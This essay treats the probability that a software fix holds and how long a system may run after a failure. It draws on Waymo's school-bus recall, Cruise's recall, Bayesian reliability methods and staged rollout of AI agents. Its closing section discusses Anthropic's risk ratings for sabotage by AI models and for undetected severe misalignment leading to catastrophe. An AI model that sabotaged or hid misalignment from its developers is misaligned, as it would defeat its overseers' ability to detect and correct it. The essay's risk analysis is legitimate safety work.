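P(no failure in W) = [q + (1 − q)exp(−λW)] × [1 − r + r exp(−νW)]

If a fix has an 80% chance of removing the original fault (q = 0.8) and a 10% chance of adding a new one (r = 0.1), and each fault, if present, would cause an average of one failure per window, the chance of no failure is 0.874 × 0.937, or 81.8%. Allowing for a new fault raises the repeat probability from 12.6% to 18.2%. An operator who took q from Yin and colleagues' figures should use a smaller r, because the incorrect fixes they counted already include some that added bugs.

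People watching for a repeat often miss the new fault because it may be nothing like the old one. Small repairs carry less of this risk than large ones. They also make it easier to tell what worked, because when a release combines a fix with a dozen other improvements, the operator has only one before-and-after comparison for all of them.

### Waymo's school-bus fix

Waymo's school-bus failures began with a change of this kind. Its software has a feature that keeps cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the feature caused no such failures until the August 20, 2025 release, which changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that release, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus and make the car drive on.

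Engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the number of times the cars passed stopped school buses. The fix was meant to keep the car stopped for a bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. The same release included other changes to how the car behaved around school buses.

Most of the public evidence comes from Austin, because all 519 of the school district's buses carry cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars from the first day of school to November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The station's later story, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026), gives a total of 24 and the dates of the most recent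 four.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 19, 2025 | The school year began in Austin |
| Mid-September | Waymo installed the faulty release on most of its fleet |
| October 17 | NHTSA opened an evaluation after a car passed a bus in Atlanta |
| November 5 | Waymo began installing the fix and told the district that updates were in place |
| November 14 | Austin's 19th violation, the last of five after Waymo's letter |
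| November 17 | Waymo finished installing the fix |
| November 20 | The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours; Waymo refused |
| December 1 | 20th violation |
| December 10 | Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| December 11, 13 and 19 | 21st to 23rd violations |
| January 12, 2026 | 24th violation, after a remote assistant's wrong answer |
| January 23 | The NTSB opened an investigation |
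| March 3 | The NTSB published preliminary facts |
| November 6 | NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo said its November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. But on December 1, one of them illegally passed a school bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, a district official said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

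In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. More violations followed the test, which was probably too short to predict them. If the cars met a stopped bus 100 times and the true failure rate was one in 2,000 encounters, the chance of seeing at least one failure was about 5%.

### Did the rate fall?

The district's figures allow a rough comparison per school day. There were 64 weekdays up to November 17 and 27 from then until January 14, excluding Labor Day, Thanksgiving week and two weeks at Christmas. The district's other days off would lower these numbers slightly.

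| Period | Violations | School days | Violations per school day |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 19 to November 17 | 19 | 64 | 0.30 |
| November 18 to January 14 | 5 | 27 | 0.19 |

The rate fell by 38%. An exact test of this change treats the total of 24 violations as fixed. If the rate had stayed the same, each violation would have had a 27/91 chance of occurring after the fix, so about seven would occur then. There would be five or fewer 24% of the time, which is far too often to rule out chance. The exact 95% interval for the change runs from an 82% fall to a 73% rise, which includes both the defence engineers' typical 0.7 and no effect. With so few school days, the district would have had to record two or fewer violations after the fix for the one-sided test to show an improvement at the usual 5% level.

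The comparison also mixes violations with different causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the August fault, so at least 7 of the 19 Austin violations before the fix presumably had some other cause. We would expect 3 violations in the next 27 school days if the fix removed the fault entirely and the other causes continued at the same rate, and 8 if the fix did nothing. The probability of exactly five violations is 9.7% in the first case and 9.1% in the second, so someone who in November gave the fix an 80% chance of working should have moved only to 81% by mid-January.

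The NTSB lists an incident on January 14 that is not among FOX 7 Austin's dates. Counting it brings the violations after the fix to six and lowers the chance that the fix worked from 81% to 61%. Other details of the count are also uncertain. December 13 was a Saturday, so either a bus was out on a weekend trip or the date is wrong. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives the Austin total as 23 in late January, one fewer than the figure two weeks earlier.

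The most important missing number is how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in Austin before and after the fix. The public has only Waymo's rough nationwide figure. If the Austin cars met 50% more buses per school day after the fix, the rate per encounter fell by 58% rather than 38%. If Waymo drove less around schools after the fix, the improvement was smaller than 38%. The dates and software versions of incidents in other cities would also help. Atlanta's schools knew of six violations in early December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), and Blad reports nine by late January. The increase suggests further failures there, although the schools may have found old ones.

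An Austin police official said that about 98% of the people cited for passing a bus in the first semester did not get a second citation, while Waymo got two dozen. As a measure of learning, this comparison is unfair to Waymo, because one person drives one car and may meet a stopped bus a few times a month, whereas every Waymo car in the city counts as the same driver. It is still relevant to anyone deciding how much to trust a software fix, because any fault left after the fix affects the whole fleet.

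### What the investigators had found by late 2026

According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA replaced its earlier evaluation with the new query and kept the total number of incidents confidential. It has said only that most came after the fix.

A majority of incidents coming after the fix doesn't prove that it failed, because the later period is much longer. Austin had about 13 weeks of term between the start of the school year and the end of the installation, and about 35 between then and the opening of the query. If the weekly rate had fallen by 60%, slightly more than half of the incidents would still have come after the installation. Waymo's fleet may also have grown. But a "majority" could mean 51% or 95%, and at 95% the weekly rate would have risen sharply.

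Waymo reports no citations since March, which is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a citation requires a camera, a reviewer and a police officer's agreement. NHTSA has not decided whether the remedy was adequate, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the NTSB expected to need 12 to 14 months, which would mean a result in early 2027.

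### The same failure by another cause

The January 12 violation shows why a working fix may not stop the failure. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that met an oncoming school bus at about 7:55 a.m. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Six vehicles, five of them with human drivers, passed the bus during that stop, and none crashed.

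The August fault played no part in this violation, so an engineer estimating e should not count the violation against the fix. To estimate the chance of any further violation, the engineer also needs s, the share of violations that the targeted fault caused before the repair. The expected number after the repair is (1 − se)λW. The fault caused 12 of the 19 violations, so s is 0.63, and a perfect fix would leave 37% of the original rate. If the operator had expected one violation per window before the repair, the chance of another after a perfect fix would be 31%, even though the old fault could no longer cause one.

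The remaining causes need their own estimates. For remote assistance, the failure rate per encounter is the fraction of encounters in which the car requests help, multiplied by the fraction of answers that wrongly tell it to go. If cars request help in one encounter out of ten and one answer in 500 wrongly tells them to go, there will be one violation in 5,000 encounters on average. A repair that makes cars more cautious could lead them to request help more often, which would increase violations caused by wrong answers even as the repair removes those caused by the software.

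### "Would not recur"

Companies often describe a fix as if q were 1. In August 2022, Cruise filed a recall report covering 80 cars after a collision on June 3. One of its driverless cars was turning left across oncoming traffic when it braked hard because it predicted that an approaching car would turn into its path. The other car, which was doing about 40 miles per hour in a right-turn lane with a limit of 25, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's rear right side. Cruise installed new software on July 6 and stated that the scenario "would not recur".

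Cruise's evidence was that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. This is good evidence about the positions and speeds in that crash, but weaker evidence about a car that comes ten miles per hour faster or swerves half a second later. Cruise also called the situation unique, but a scenario defined narrowly enough will never recur, whether or not anyone repairs the software.

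Cruise could have estimated the probability of a repeat from the recall report, which gives one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this type. At that rate, the old software had a 55% chance of another incident in the next 100,000 turns. If Cruise was 95% sure that the fix worked, it could have reported a 2.8% chance of a repeat over those turns. If it was 80% sure (q = 0.8), the chance would have been 11%. Readers could then have disputed Cruise's confidence in the fix, whereas "would not recur" gave them no probability to dispute.

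It would have taken a long time for road experience to justify the stronger wording. To show with 95% confidence that the new rate was below a tenth of the old one, Cruise would have needed about 3.7 million turns without a repeat, or 30 times its record before the update. Straight after the crash, Cruise took a more reliable measure and stopped its cars from making these turns. With no turns, the probability of a repeat was zero, whatever the quality of the software. Cruise brought the turns back gradually after the update. When it recalled its software again in 2023, it did publish a rate, but only for the version before the repair.

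### Known and unknown faults

A repair addresses a known fault, but the next failure may come from an undiscovered one. Derek Jones (2026), in *Estimating time to next fault report*, told a mailing list of safety engineers that the expected wait for the next report depends on whether it concerns a fault already found or a new one. The derivation is in *Modelling time to next reported fault* (2026), a post on Jones's blog, Shape of Code, and assumes that the program and the number of active users stay the same.

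For known faults, Jones treats the reports of each fault as a Poisson process and adds up the rates. If users report one fault every 10 days on average, a second every 20 days and a third every 60 days, the combined rate is 1/10 + 1/20 + 1/60, or one report every six days. An operator can include fixes in this sum. A fix with q = 0.8 for the first fault would cut the expected number of reports in the next 30 days from 5 to 2.6.

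Jones's own data do not fully fit the assumption of constant rates. Repeat reports of the same fault arrive at longer and longer intervals, because each person usually reports a fault only once and fewer people are left to report it. Reports can jump again when new users arrive. An operator who sees fewer complaints after a patch might therefore credit the patch for a drop that happened only because users had stopped reporting the fault.

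For unknown faults, the calculation needs the number of faults still hidden and how often each would show itself. Jones assumes that the rates follow an exponential distribution, with many faults that rarely appear and a few that appear often, and asked several language models for the resulting formula. ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok gave the same one. It simplifies if the operator supplies the amount of use so far, E, and the number of hidden faults, N:

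P(a new fault appears within W) = 1 − ((h + E)/(h + E + W))^N

Here h is the amount of use after which half of the original faults would have been reported at least once. If h is 12 months and the program has run for 6 months, the chance of a new fault in the next 6 months is 44% with two hidden faults and 87% with seven.

Martyn Thomas (2026), in a reply under the same title, called the analysis "totally useless". He objected that it fits curves to poor data, gives no error probabilities and does not examine the underlying mechanisms. Jones answered that these are the simplest models with the fewest unknowns, and that allowing for more variation would add more. The objection is much stronger against the formula for hidden faults. An operator with many duplicate reports can check the formula for known faults against next month's reports, but a single failure is not enough to tell whether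 a system has two hidden faults or seven.

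## Deciding how long the system may run

An operator who can estimate the chance of a repeat can also work backwards, by choosing the highest chance they will accept and calculating how much use stays below it. If the tolerated chance is p, setting 1 − exp(−λW) equal to p gives the longest window:

W = −ln(1 − p)/λ

For a tolerance of 5%, −ln(0.95) is 0.051, so a system that fails once every six months on average may run for 5.1% of six months, or about nine days.

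### What a short record allows

The nine-day limit applies only if the operator knows the failure rate. After one failure in an exposure E, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate is 4.74/E. (The earlier figure of 5.57 came from a two-sided interval.) At that rate, keeping the chance of another failure to 5% limits the run to (0.051/4.74)E, or about 1% of E, which is about two days for a six-month record.

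| Tolerated chance of a failure | Using the best guess at the rate | Averaging over possible rates, a = 1/2 | Using the 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 days | 1.2 days | 9 hours |
| 5% | 9.3 days | 6.3 days | 2.0 days |
| 20% | 41 days | 29 days | 8.6 days |

The last column is cautious in two ways, because the operator wants to be 95% sure that the chance of another failure is below 5%. The middle column already includes the uncertainty about the failure rate, so it suits an operator who accepts the default prior. A regulator who doesn't accept that prior may insist on the last column.

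A record with no failures allows only a slightly longer run. After six months without a failure, an operator who uses the rule of three and accepts a 5% chance of failure can run the system for three more days. To run it for months, the operator needs evidence from outside the record, such as the system's design, its test results or the history of earlier versions.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

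A prior is the usual way to bring in such evidence, but a complete prior gives a weight to every possible failure rate, and few operators could defend all those weights. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less:

1. The operator states a few beliefs they can defend, such as "we are 90% sure that this version is free of the fault".
2. They consider every prior that fits those beliefs, including very odd ones.
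3. They update each prior with the record and report the highest chance of failure that any of them gives.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) show in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the worst prior puts all its weight on a few rates, one for each range of rates that the operator has a belief about. This makes the worst prior easier to find.

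Suppose the operator is 90% sure that the system is free of the fault, and it has run without a failure for as long as the planned window. The belief leaves a 10% chance that the fault is present but doesn't restrict how often it would cause a failure. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the record without failing. As with the all-or-nothing fix, the chance of a failure in the next window is the updated chance that the fault is present, 0.1x/(0.9 + 0.1x), times the 1 − x chance that it then causes one:

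0.1x(1 − x)/(0.9 + 0.1x)

| Failures expected per window if the fault is present | Chance that it is present after the clean record | Chance that a faulty system fails in the next window | Chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 7.6% | 26% | 2.0% |
| 0.72 | 5.1% | 51% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.55% | 95% | 0.5% |

The chance of a failure in the next window is highest, at about 2.6%, when the fault causes 0.72 failures per window. A fault with a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already, and one with a much lower rate probably won't cause one in the next window. A prior that spreads the 10% over several rates gives a weighted average of the chances for each rate, so the result can't exceed this maximum.

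With the default prior a = 1/2, the same clean record gave a 29% chance of a failure. The belief therefore reduces the estimate roughly elevenfold, even with the most pessimistic prior that fits it. Other beliefs and windows give these worst cases:

| Belief that the system is free of the fault | Window a tenth of the record | Same length | Five times as long | Any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6% | 17% | 35% | 50% |
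| 80% | 0.8% | 5.6% | 12% | 20% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 6.0% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.04% | 0.25% | 0.6% | 1% |

The 5.6% for an 80% belief is close to the 5.3% calculated for the all-or-nothing fix after one clean window. Only the 5.3% calculation requires the failure rate before the repair.

At a 5% tolerance, a 90% belief allows a window about three times as long as the clean record, while the rule of three, which doesn't use that belief, allowed a window one fifty-eighth the length of that record.

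An operator can also include their own beliefs in the estimate. If they are 90% sure that the fault is absent and 99% sure that it would cause at most 0.1 failures per window, the worst-case chance of failure in a window as long as the record falls from 2.6% to 1.0%.

### Where a 90% belief could come from

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest two ways to put a number on such a belief for aircraft software. One is to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of requirements would ever fail because of flaws the requirements are meant to prevent. The other is to count how many such systems have been in service without that kind of failure. Zhao and colleagues would base their initial figure for driverless cars on a similar count, lower it to allow for doubts about the data, and raise it again if simulated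 driving produced no failures.

An AI operator could estimate the chance that its next fix will hold from its record of past fixes. By Laplace's rule, eight successes out of eight give a 90% chance. Few operators have a record that good, and the latest fault may be harder to fix than the earlier ones.

The belief also has to concern something that could plausibly be free of faults. Language models choose their replies partly at random, so nobody should be 90% sure that one will never write anything harmful. It is easier to be that sure that a short, thoroughly verified program that checks every delete command from a coding agent has no faults. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, make a similar distinction between a self-moving crane in a factory, where a simple safety monitor might be faultless, and a driverless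 car for sale to the public, where they would not expect it.

People can also be overconfident in simple systems. Bishop and colleagues note that the first control software for the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it, and that early Space Shuttle software failed to start properly on one flight in 67.

For complex systems, the claim "fails less often than some very low limit" replaces "free of the fault". This is easier to believe, but the estimated failure rate can never fall below the limit. If an operator sets the limit at one failure per 1,000 uses, even a billion uses without a failure would not bring the estimate below that. The operator would need other evidence, such as more simulation, to justify a lower limit.

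### What a failure does to the belief

A single failure from a fault the operator believed was absent proves them wrong. Their 90% confidence drops to zero, the remaining priors include some with extremely high failure rates, and the worst-case chance of another failure becomes 100%. The method then gives no useful estimate, so the operator must return to counting failures. Bishop and colleagues think a total loss of confidence is reasonable early on. If the target is less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres is a very strong warning.

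If the operator believed only that the failure rate was very low, failure-free use can restore confidence after a failure, but the amount needed depends on how detailed the log is. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether a driverless car may carry out a planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The assessor starts 90% sure that it makes at most about one error in nine billion decisions, and wants to be 95% sure that it meets a looser limit. After about 900 billion correct decisions, the monitor makes one error.

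Restoring the 95% confidence takes about 10 billion more correct decisions if the log doesn't record which kind of error occurred, and about 10 trillion if it does. If the assessor can't rule out that one kind of error almost never happens in a good monitor, no number of correct decisions will restore that confidence.

A more detailed log makes recovery harder because it records whether a failure was a danger the monitor missed. A pessimist could believe that any monitor good enough to approve would hardly ever miss a danger, and would then treat one missed danger as strong evidence against this monitor. The less detailed log leaves out this evidence, so using it gives an optimistic answer even with a method designed to be pessimistic. When there have been no failures, the detail makes no difference.

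These counts are far higher than most operators will ever record. Logging each failure's type is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and the type is hard to reconstruct later.

### Staged deployment

Rushby and colleagues used belief in fault-freeness to explain how regulators can approve aircraft software with so little flight testing. The rule for commercial aircraft is that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type, which might mean 100 million to a billion flights. Tests before certification might provide about 1,000. If P is the probability that the software is free of faults and f is the chance that faulty software fails on a given flight, the chance of getting through n flights is:

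P + (1 − P)(1 − f)^n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. If certifiers are 99% sure the software has no faults, the chance of no failure is therefore at least 99% over any number of flights. Certifiers also want some protection in case the software is faulty, and 1,000 test flights provide hardly any over a billion flights. Rushby and colleagues answer that certifiers initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If no failures occur in those months, the longer record can support the next six months with a larger fleet.

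With a 90% belief and a 5% tolerance, each clean stage allows a window three times as long as the record, so the total record quadruples. Eight stages would take it from 1,000 flights to 66 million, slightly more than the 62 million that the Airbus A320 series had made when the paper came out. The same arithmetic works for an AI agent that begins with 10,000 clean test runs, if those runs resemble real use:

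| Stage | Clean runs so far | Next window with a 90% belief | Next window from the record alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 171 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 120,000 | 685 |
| 3 | 160,000 | 480,000 | 2,740 |

The 5% applies to each stage separately, so the chance of a failure across all stages can be higher, although it can't exceed 10% if the 90% belief is right. An operator with an 80% belief who keeps extending the window, accepting a 5% risk each time, could end up accepting a total risk of up to 20%, so a limit for the whole programme is worth setting as well.

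Bishop and colleagues worked out how much a growing fleet shortens this schedule. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, total mileage grows with the square of time. A window of k times the record then lasts only √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as the cars have been running. For k = 3 that is 1, so a year without failures supports one more year instead of three. In another of their examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The period over which it can be confident drops to about ten months. If it instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period stays above 15 months.

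Use of an AI service can grow quickly. If it doubles every three months, total use to date also doubles about every three months. A period that quadruples that total then lasts only about six months, however long the service has already run without a failure.

For driverless cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues recommend the method only for the early period, because it requires a record with no accidents and even a safe fleet will eventually have one. In their example, a decision maker is 80% sure that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres and accepts a 10% chance of an accident. One test car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. If there are no accidents in those 13 car-months, the nine cars may continue for another 4.3 months.

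### When a clean record lowers confidence

If all the runs in a staged deployment happen under similar conditions, many of them may amount to one test repeated, so a series of clean runs may be weaker evidence than staged deployment assumes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that ignoring this possibility can make reliability claims extremely optimistic. Their model adds one unknown, the chance that a failure follows another failure. If that chance is very high, failures and successes both come in long streaks, so even unreliable software can pass a long test.

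Under worst-case reasoning, a longer clean test can make an operator less confident that failures are independent. Suppose the operator is initially 90% sure that an agent fails independently in one run out of 10,000. The other possibility is that the agent always fails under certain conditions, which have a 10% chance of being present and are either present or absent for the whole test. If failures are independent, a clean record becomes less likely as the test gets longer. If they depend on the conditions, the chance of a clean record is 90% for a test of any length. The operator's confidence that failures are independent is therefore 90% after 1,000 clean runs, 79% after 10,000 and below 0.1% after 100,000.

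Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found the same pattern in more general models. Unless the assessor is confident enough beforehand, testing without failures eventually lowers their confidence, and in some cases they would have been more confident after seeing a few failures than after seeing none. In the 2026 study of the driverless-car monitor, worst-case confidence rose at first but eventually fell towards zero if there was any doubt that the tests were independent. The smaller the doubt, the longer this confidence stayed close to its value for independent tests.

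Part of this comes from assuming the worst case. The agent might fail less often than one time in 10,000, which would also explain a clean record, but the worst-case calculation leaves that possibility out unless the operator has stated a belief about it. A record that looks too good is still worth investigating, and the operator can check whether the monitor still catches planted failures and whether the runs vary as much as real use does.

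### Carrying evidence over to a new version or setting

*Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for a driverless-car safety system, takes the strict view that evidence from miles driven becomes invalid as soon as anyone changes the code. Under that rule, an AI service with monthly updates would have to start collecting evidence again every month. Counting all use from before an update in full would be easier but could hide a new fault, as it would have in Waymo's school-bus case.

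Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much of the old record to keep. In their example, a driverless car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with the same software. They make three assumptions:

- In each season, the assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most one driving scenario out of 10,000.
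- They are 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter, partly because difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total.
- The car has had no failures in either season.

The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario out of 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, worst-case confidence in this is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would, so each winter scenario counts for roughly an eighth of a summer one. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

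The figure of one eighth depends on the assumed numbers and does not apply generally. The method also doesn't yet cover changes to the system itself, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave for later work. For AI services, the hardest part would be justifying the 90%. An operator who adds a confirmation step before every deletion has a good argument that the new version is no more likely to delete data by mistake. Switching to a new model provides no such argument, because the new model may fail in ways the old one never did. Replaying recent traffic through the new model could support the claim, but only for failures common enough to appear in the replay.

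### Whether the prior carries the conclusion

One objection is that the operator starts with 90% confidence and ends with 97%, so most of the final confidence was there from the start. This objection is correct for long windows. Bishop and colleagues calculate that to be 95% sure of no failure over a period 100 times as long as the record, the operator must have been about 95% sure before collecting any of it.

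*SCSC Talk* (2022), which introduces a seminar talk on testing driverless cars, makes a stronger objection. It argues that relying on failure-free testing so far, or on a claim that the system is "probably perfect", exposes other road users to undue risk, because if the belief is wrong, the error is discovered when members of the public are hurt. Phased releases of updates, it argues, have the same problem. It proposes extending deployment only as the safety case improves. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, for why the system is safe enough.

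Bishop and colleagues reply that their method shows what the existing evidence supports and "does not create evidence out of thin air". The record does help for moderate windows. An operator who is 82% sure beforehand can be 95% sure of getting through a window the same length as the clean record. The method also reduces the prior to one or two numbers that other people can challenge, whereas a complete prior contains many assumptions they may never notice.

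If an operator claims 90% confidence but the evidence justifies only 60%, the worst-case chance of a failure over a window as long as the record is 13% instead of 2.6%. Operators who have just had a failure have reason to take this seriously, since they were presumably confident in the system before it failed too.

The two sides may be closer than they appear. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept that developers may have to deploy cars while still uncertain how safe they are. They require evidence that the expected level of safety is acceptable, and feedback from the road that reduces the uncertainty quickly. Their approach also needs a prior judgement. A sensible compromise is to use conservative Bayesian inference only for periods up to a few times as long as the existing record, and to have someone outside the development team set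 the starting belief.

### Rules to fix in advance

An operator should decide how to respond to failures and changes before the window starts. After a second failure, there will be pressure to call it a different problem, and after a clean month, pressure to extend the window. For an agent with 40,000 clean runs since a fix, a 90% belief in the fix and a 5% tolerance, the rules might be:

| Event | Response |
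|---|---|
| The agent completes 120,000 more runs without a failure | Add them to the record and calculate the next window |
| Use grows faster than planned | End the window at 120,000 runs, however early that comes |
| The same fault causes another failure | Pause the agent, drop the 90% belief and recalculate from the failure count |
| A different fault causes an equally severe failure | Pause the agent and recalculate the chance of any severe failure |
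| The monitor stops working | Leave out the runs it missed |
| The model changes | Start a new record |
| The agent gets a new tool or a new kind of customer | Start a new record, or count old runs at a discount chosen in advance |

The third rule has the largest effect. Suppose the fault causes a failure halfway through the window, when the agent has made 100,000 runs since the fix. For a record that stops at its first failure, the predictive formula with a = 0 and a 5% tolerance allows further runs equal to one nineteenth of the record. The operator expected another 60,000 runs but can now justify only about 5,300. If they install a second fix, they need a new argument that it works, and the failure of the first is evidence against starting at 90% confidence again.

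Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may move the failure rate up and down without steadily lowering it. An operator could therefore decide in advance to revoke the agent permission that makes the failure possible if two fixes fail.

The results in Salako and Muhammad's 2026 study likewise apply only between significant updates or changes in operating conditions. The operator has to define "significant". The safest definition covers any change that could affect the fault, including changes to the monitor and unannounced changes to a hosted model. The operator can detect unannounced changes only by testing regularly.

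### Risk ratings in words

AI developers face the same decision about catastrophic risks, usually with no past catastrophes to count. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its models, including those it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February gave these ratings:

| Risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
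| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

An April update rated one model's risk as very low but higher than that of earlier models. The rating doesn't show whether the risk rose by 10% or tenfold.

In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company said its own arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was also less sure of its assessment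 of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in capability.

Numbers would make the change from "very low" to "low" easier to interpret, because the labels don't show how much the risk rose. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe before the next report is 1 in 1,000 if the company's arguments are sound and 1 in 100 if they are not. If the chance that the arguments are unsound rises from 5% to 20%, the overall chance roughly doubles, from 0.15% to 0.28%, and readers can decide whether that increase matters.

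Probabilities expressed in words are also hard to combine. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that widespread, undetected severe misalignment is "very unlikely", and that if it exists, the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is 0.4% if those phrases mean 1% and 60%, but 4.9% if they mean 10% and 51%. Both readings are reasonable, and many people would accept the first risk but not the second.

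A rating in words also can't be converted to another period. A chance of 1 in 1,000 per four-month reporting period adds up to about 1.5% over five years, but a rating of "very low" for four months might become "low" or "moderate" over five years.

The argument for stating the risk in words is that any number would rest almost entirely on judgement. The operator of a coding agent can count runs and failures, but Anthropic has no record of catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. A figure of 0.1% might look like a measurement, and a mistake in it would rarely show up in the results. If the true chance were 1% per period, ten times the stated figure, 99 periods out of 100 would still pass without a catastrophe.

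Outside reviewers can also assess the reasoning without a number. METR (2026) found in May that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. METR had extensive access to internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered in August was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

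The case for using numbers is much stronger for failures that an operator can count. For catastrophes, a developer could keep verbal ratings but define each one as a range of probabilities. For example, "very low" could mean a chance of less than 1 in 1,000 before the next report. Readers could then combine ratings and compare them with the risk they are willing to accept, and the ranges would not suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

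Developers could also give probabilities for less serious events that happen often enough to check the estimates. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had access to its models. The company missed this in its February report, and in August it raised its rating of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low". It found no clearly concerning misuse, but said the discovery made other unknown gaps of this kind more likely. It could have stated the chance of finding another such gap before the next report, and readers would have started to learn within six months how good its estimates are.
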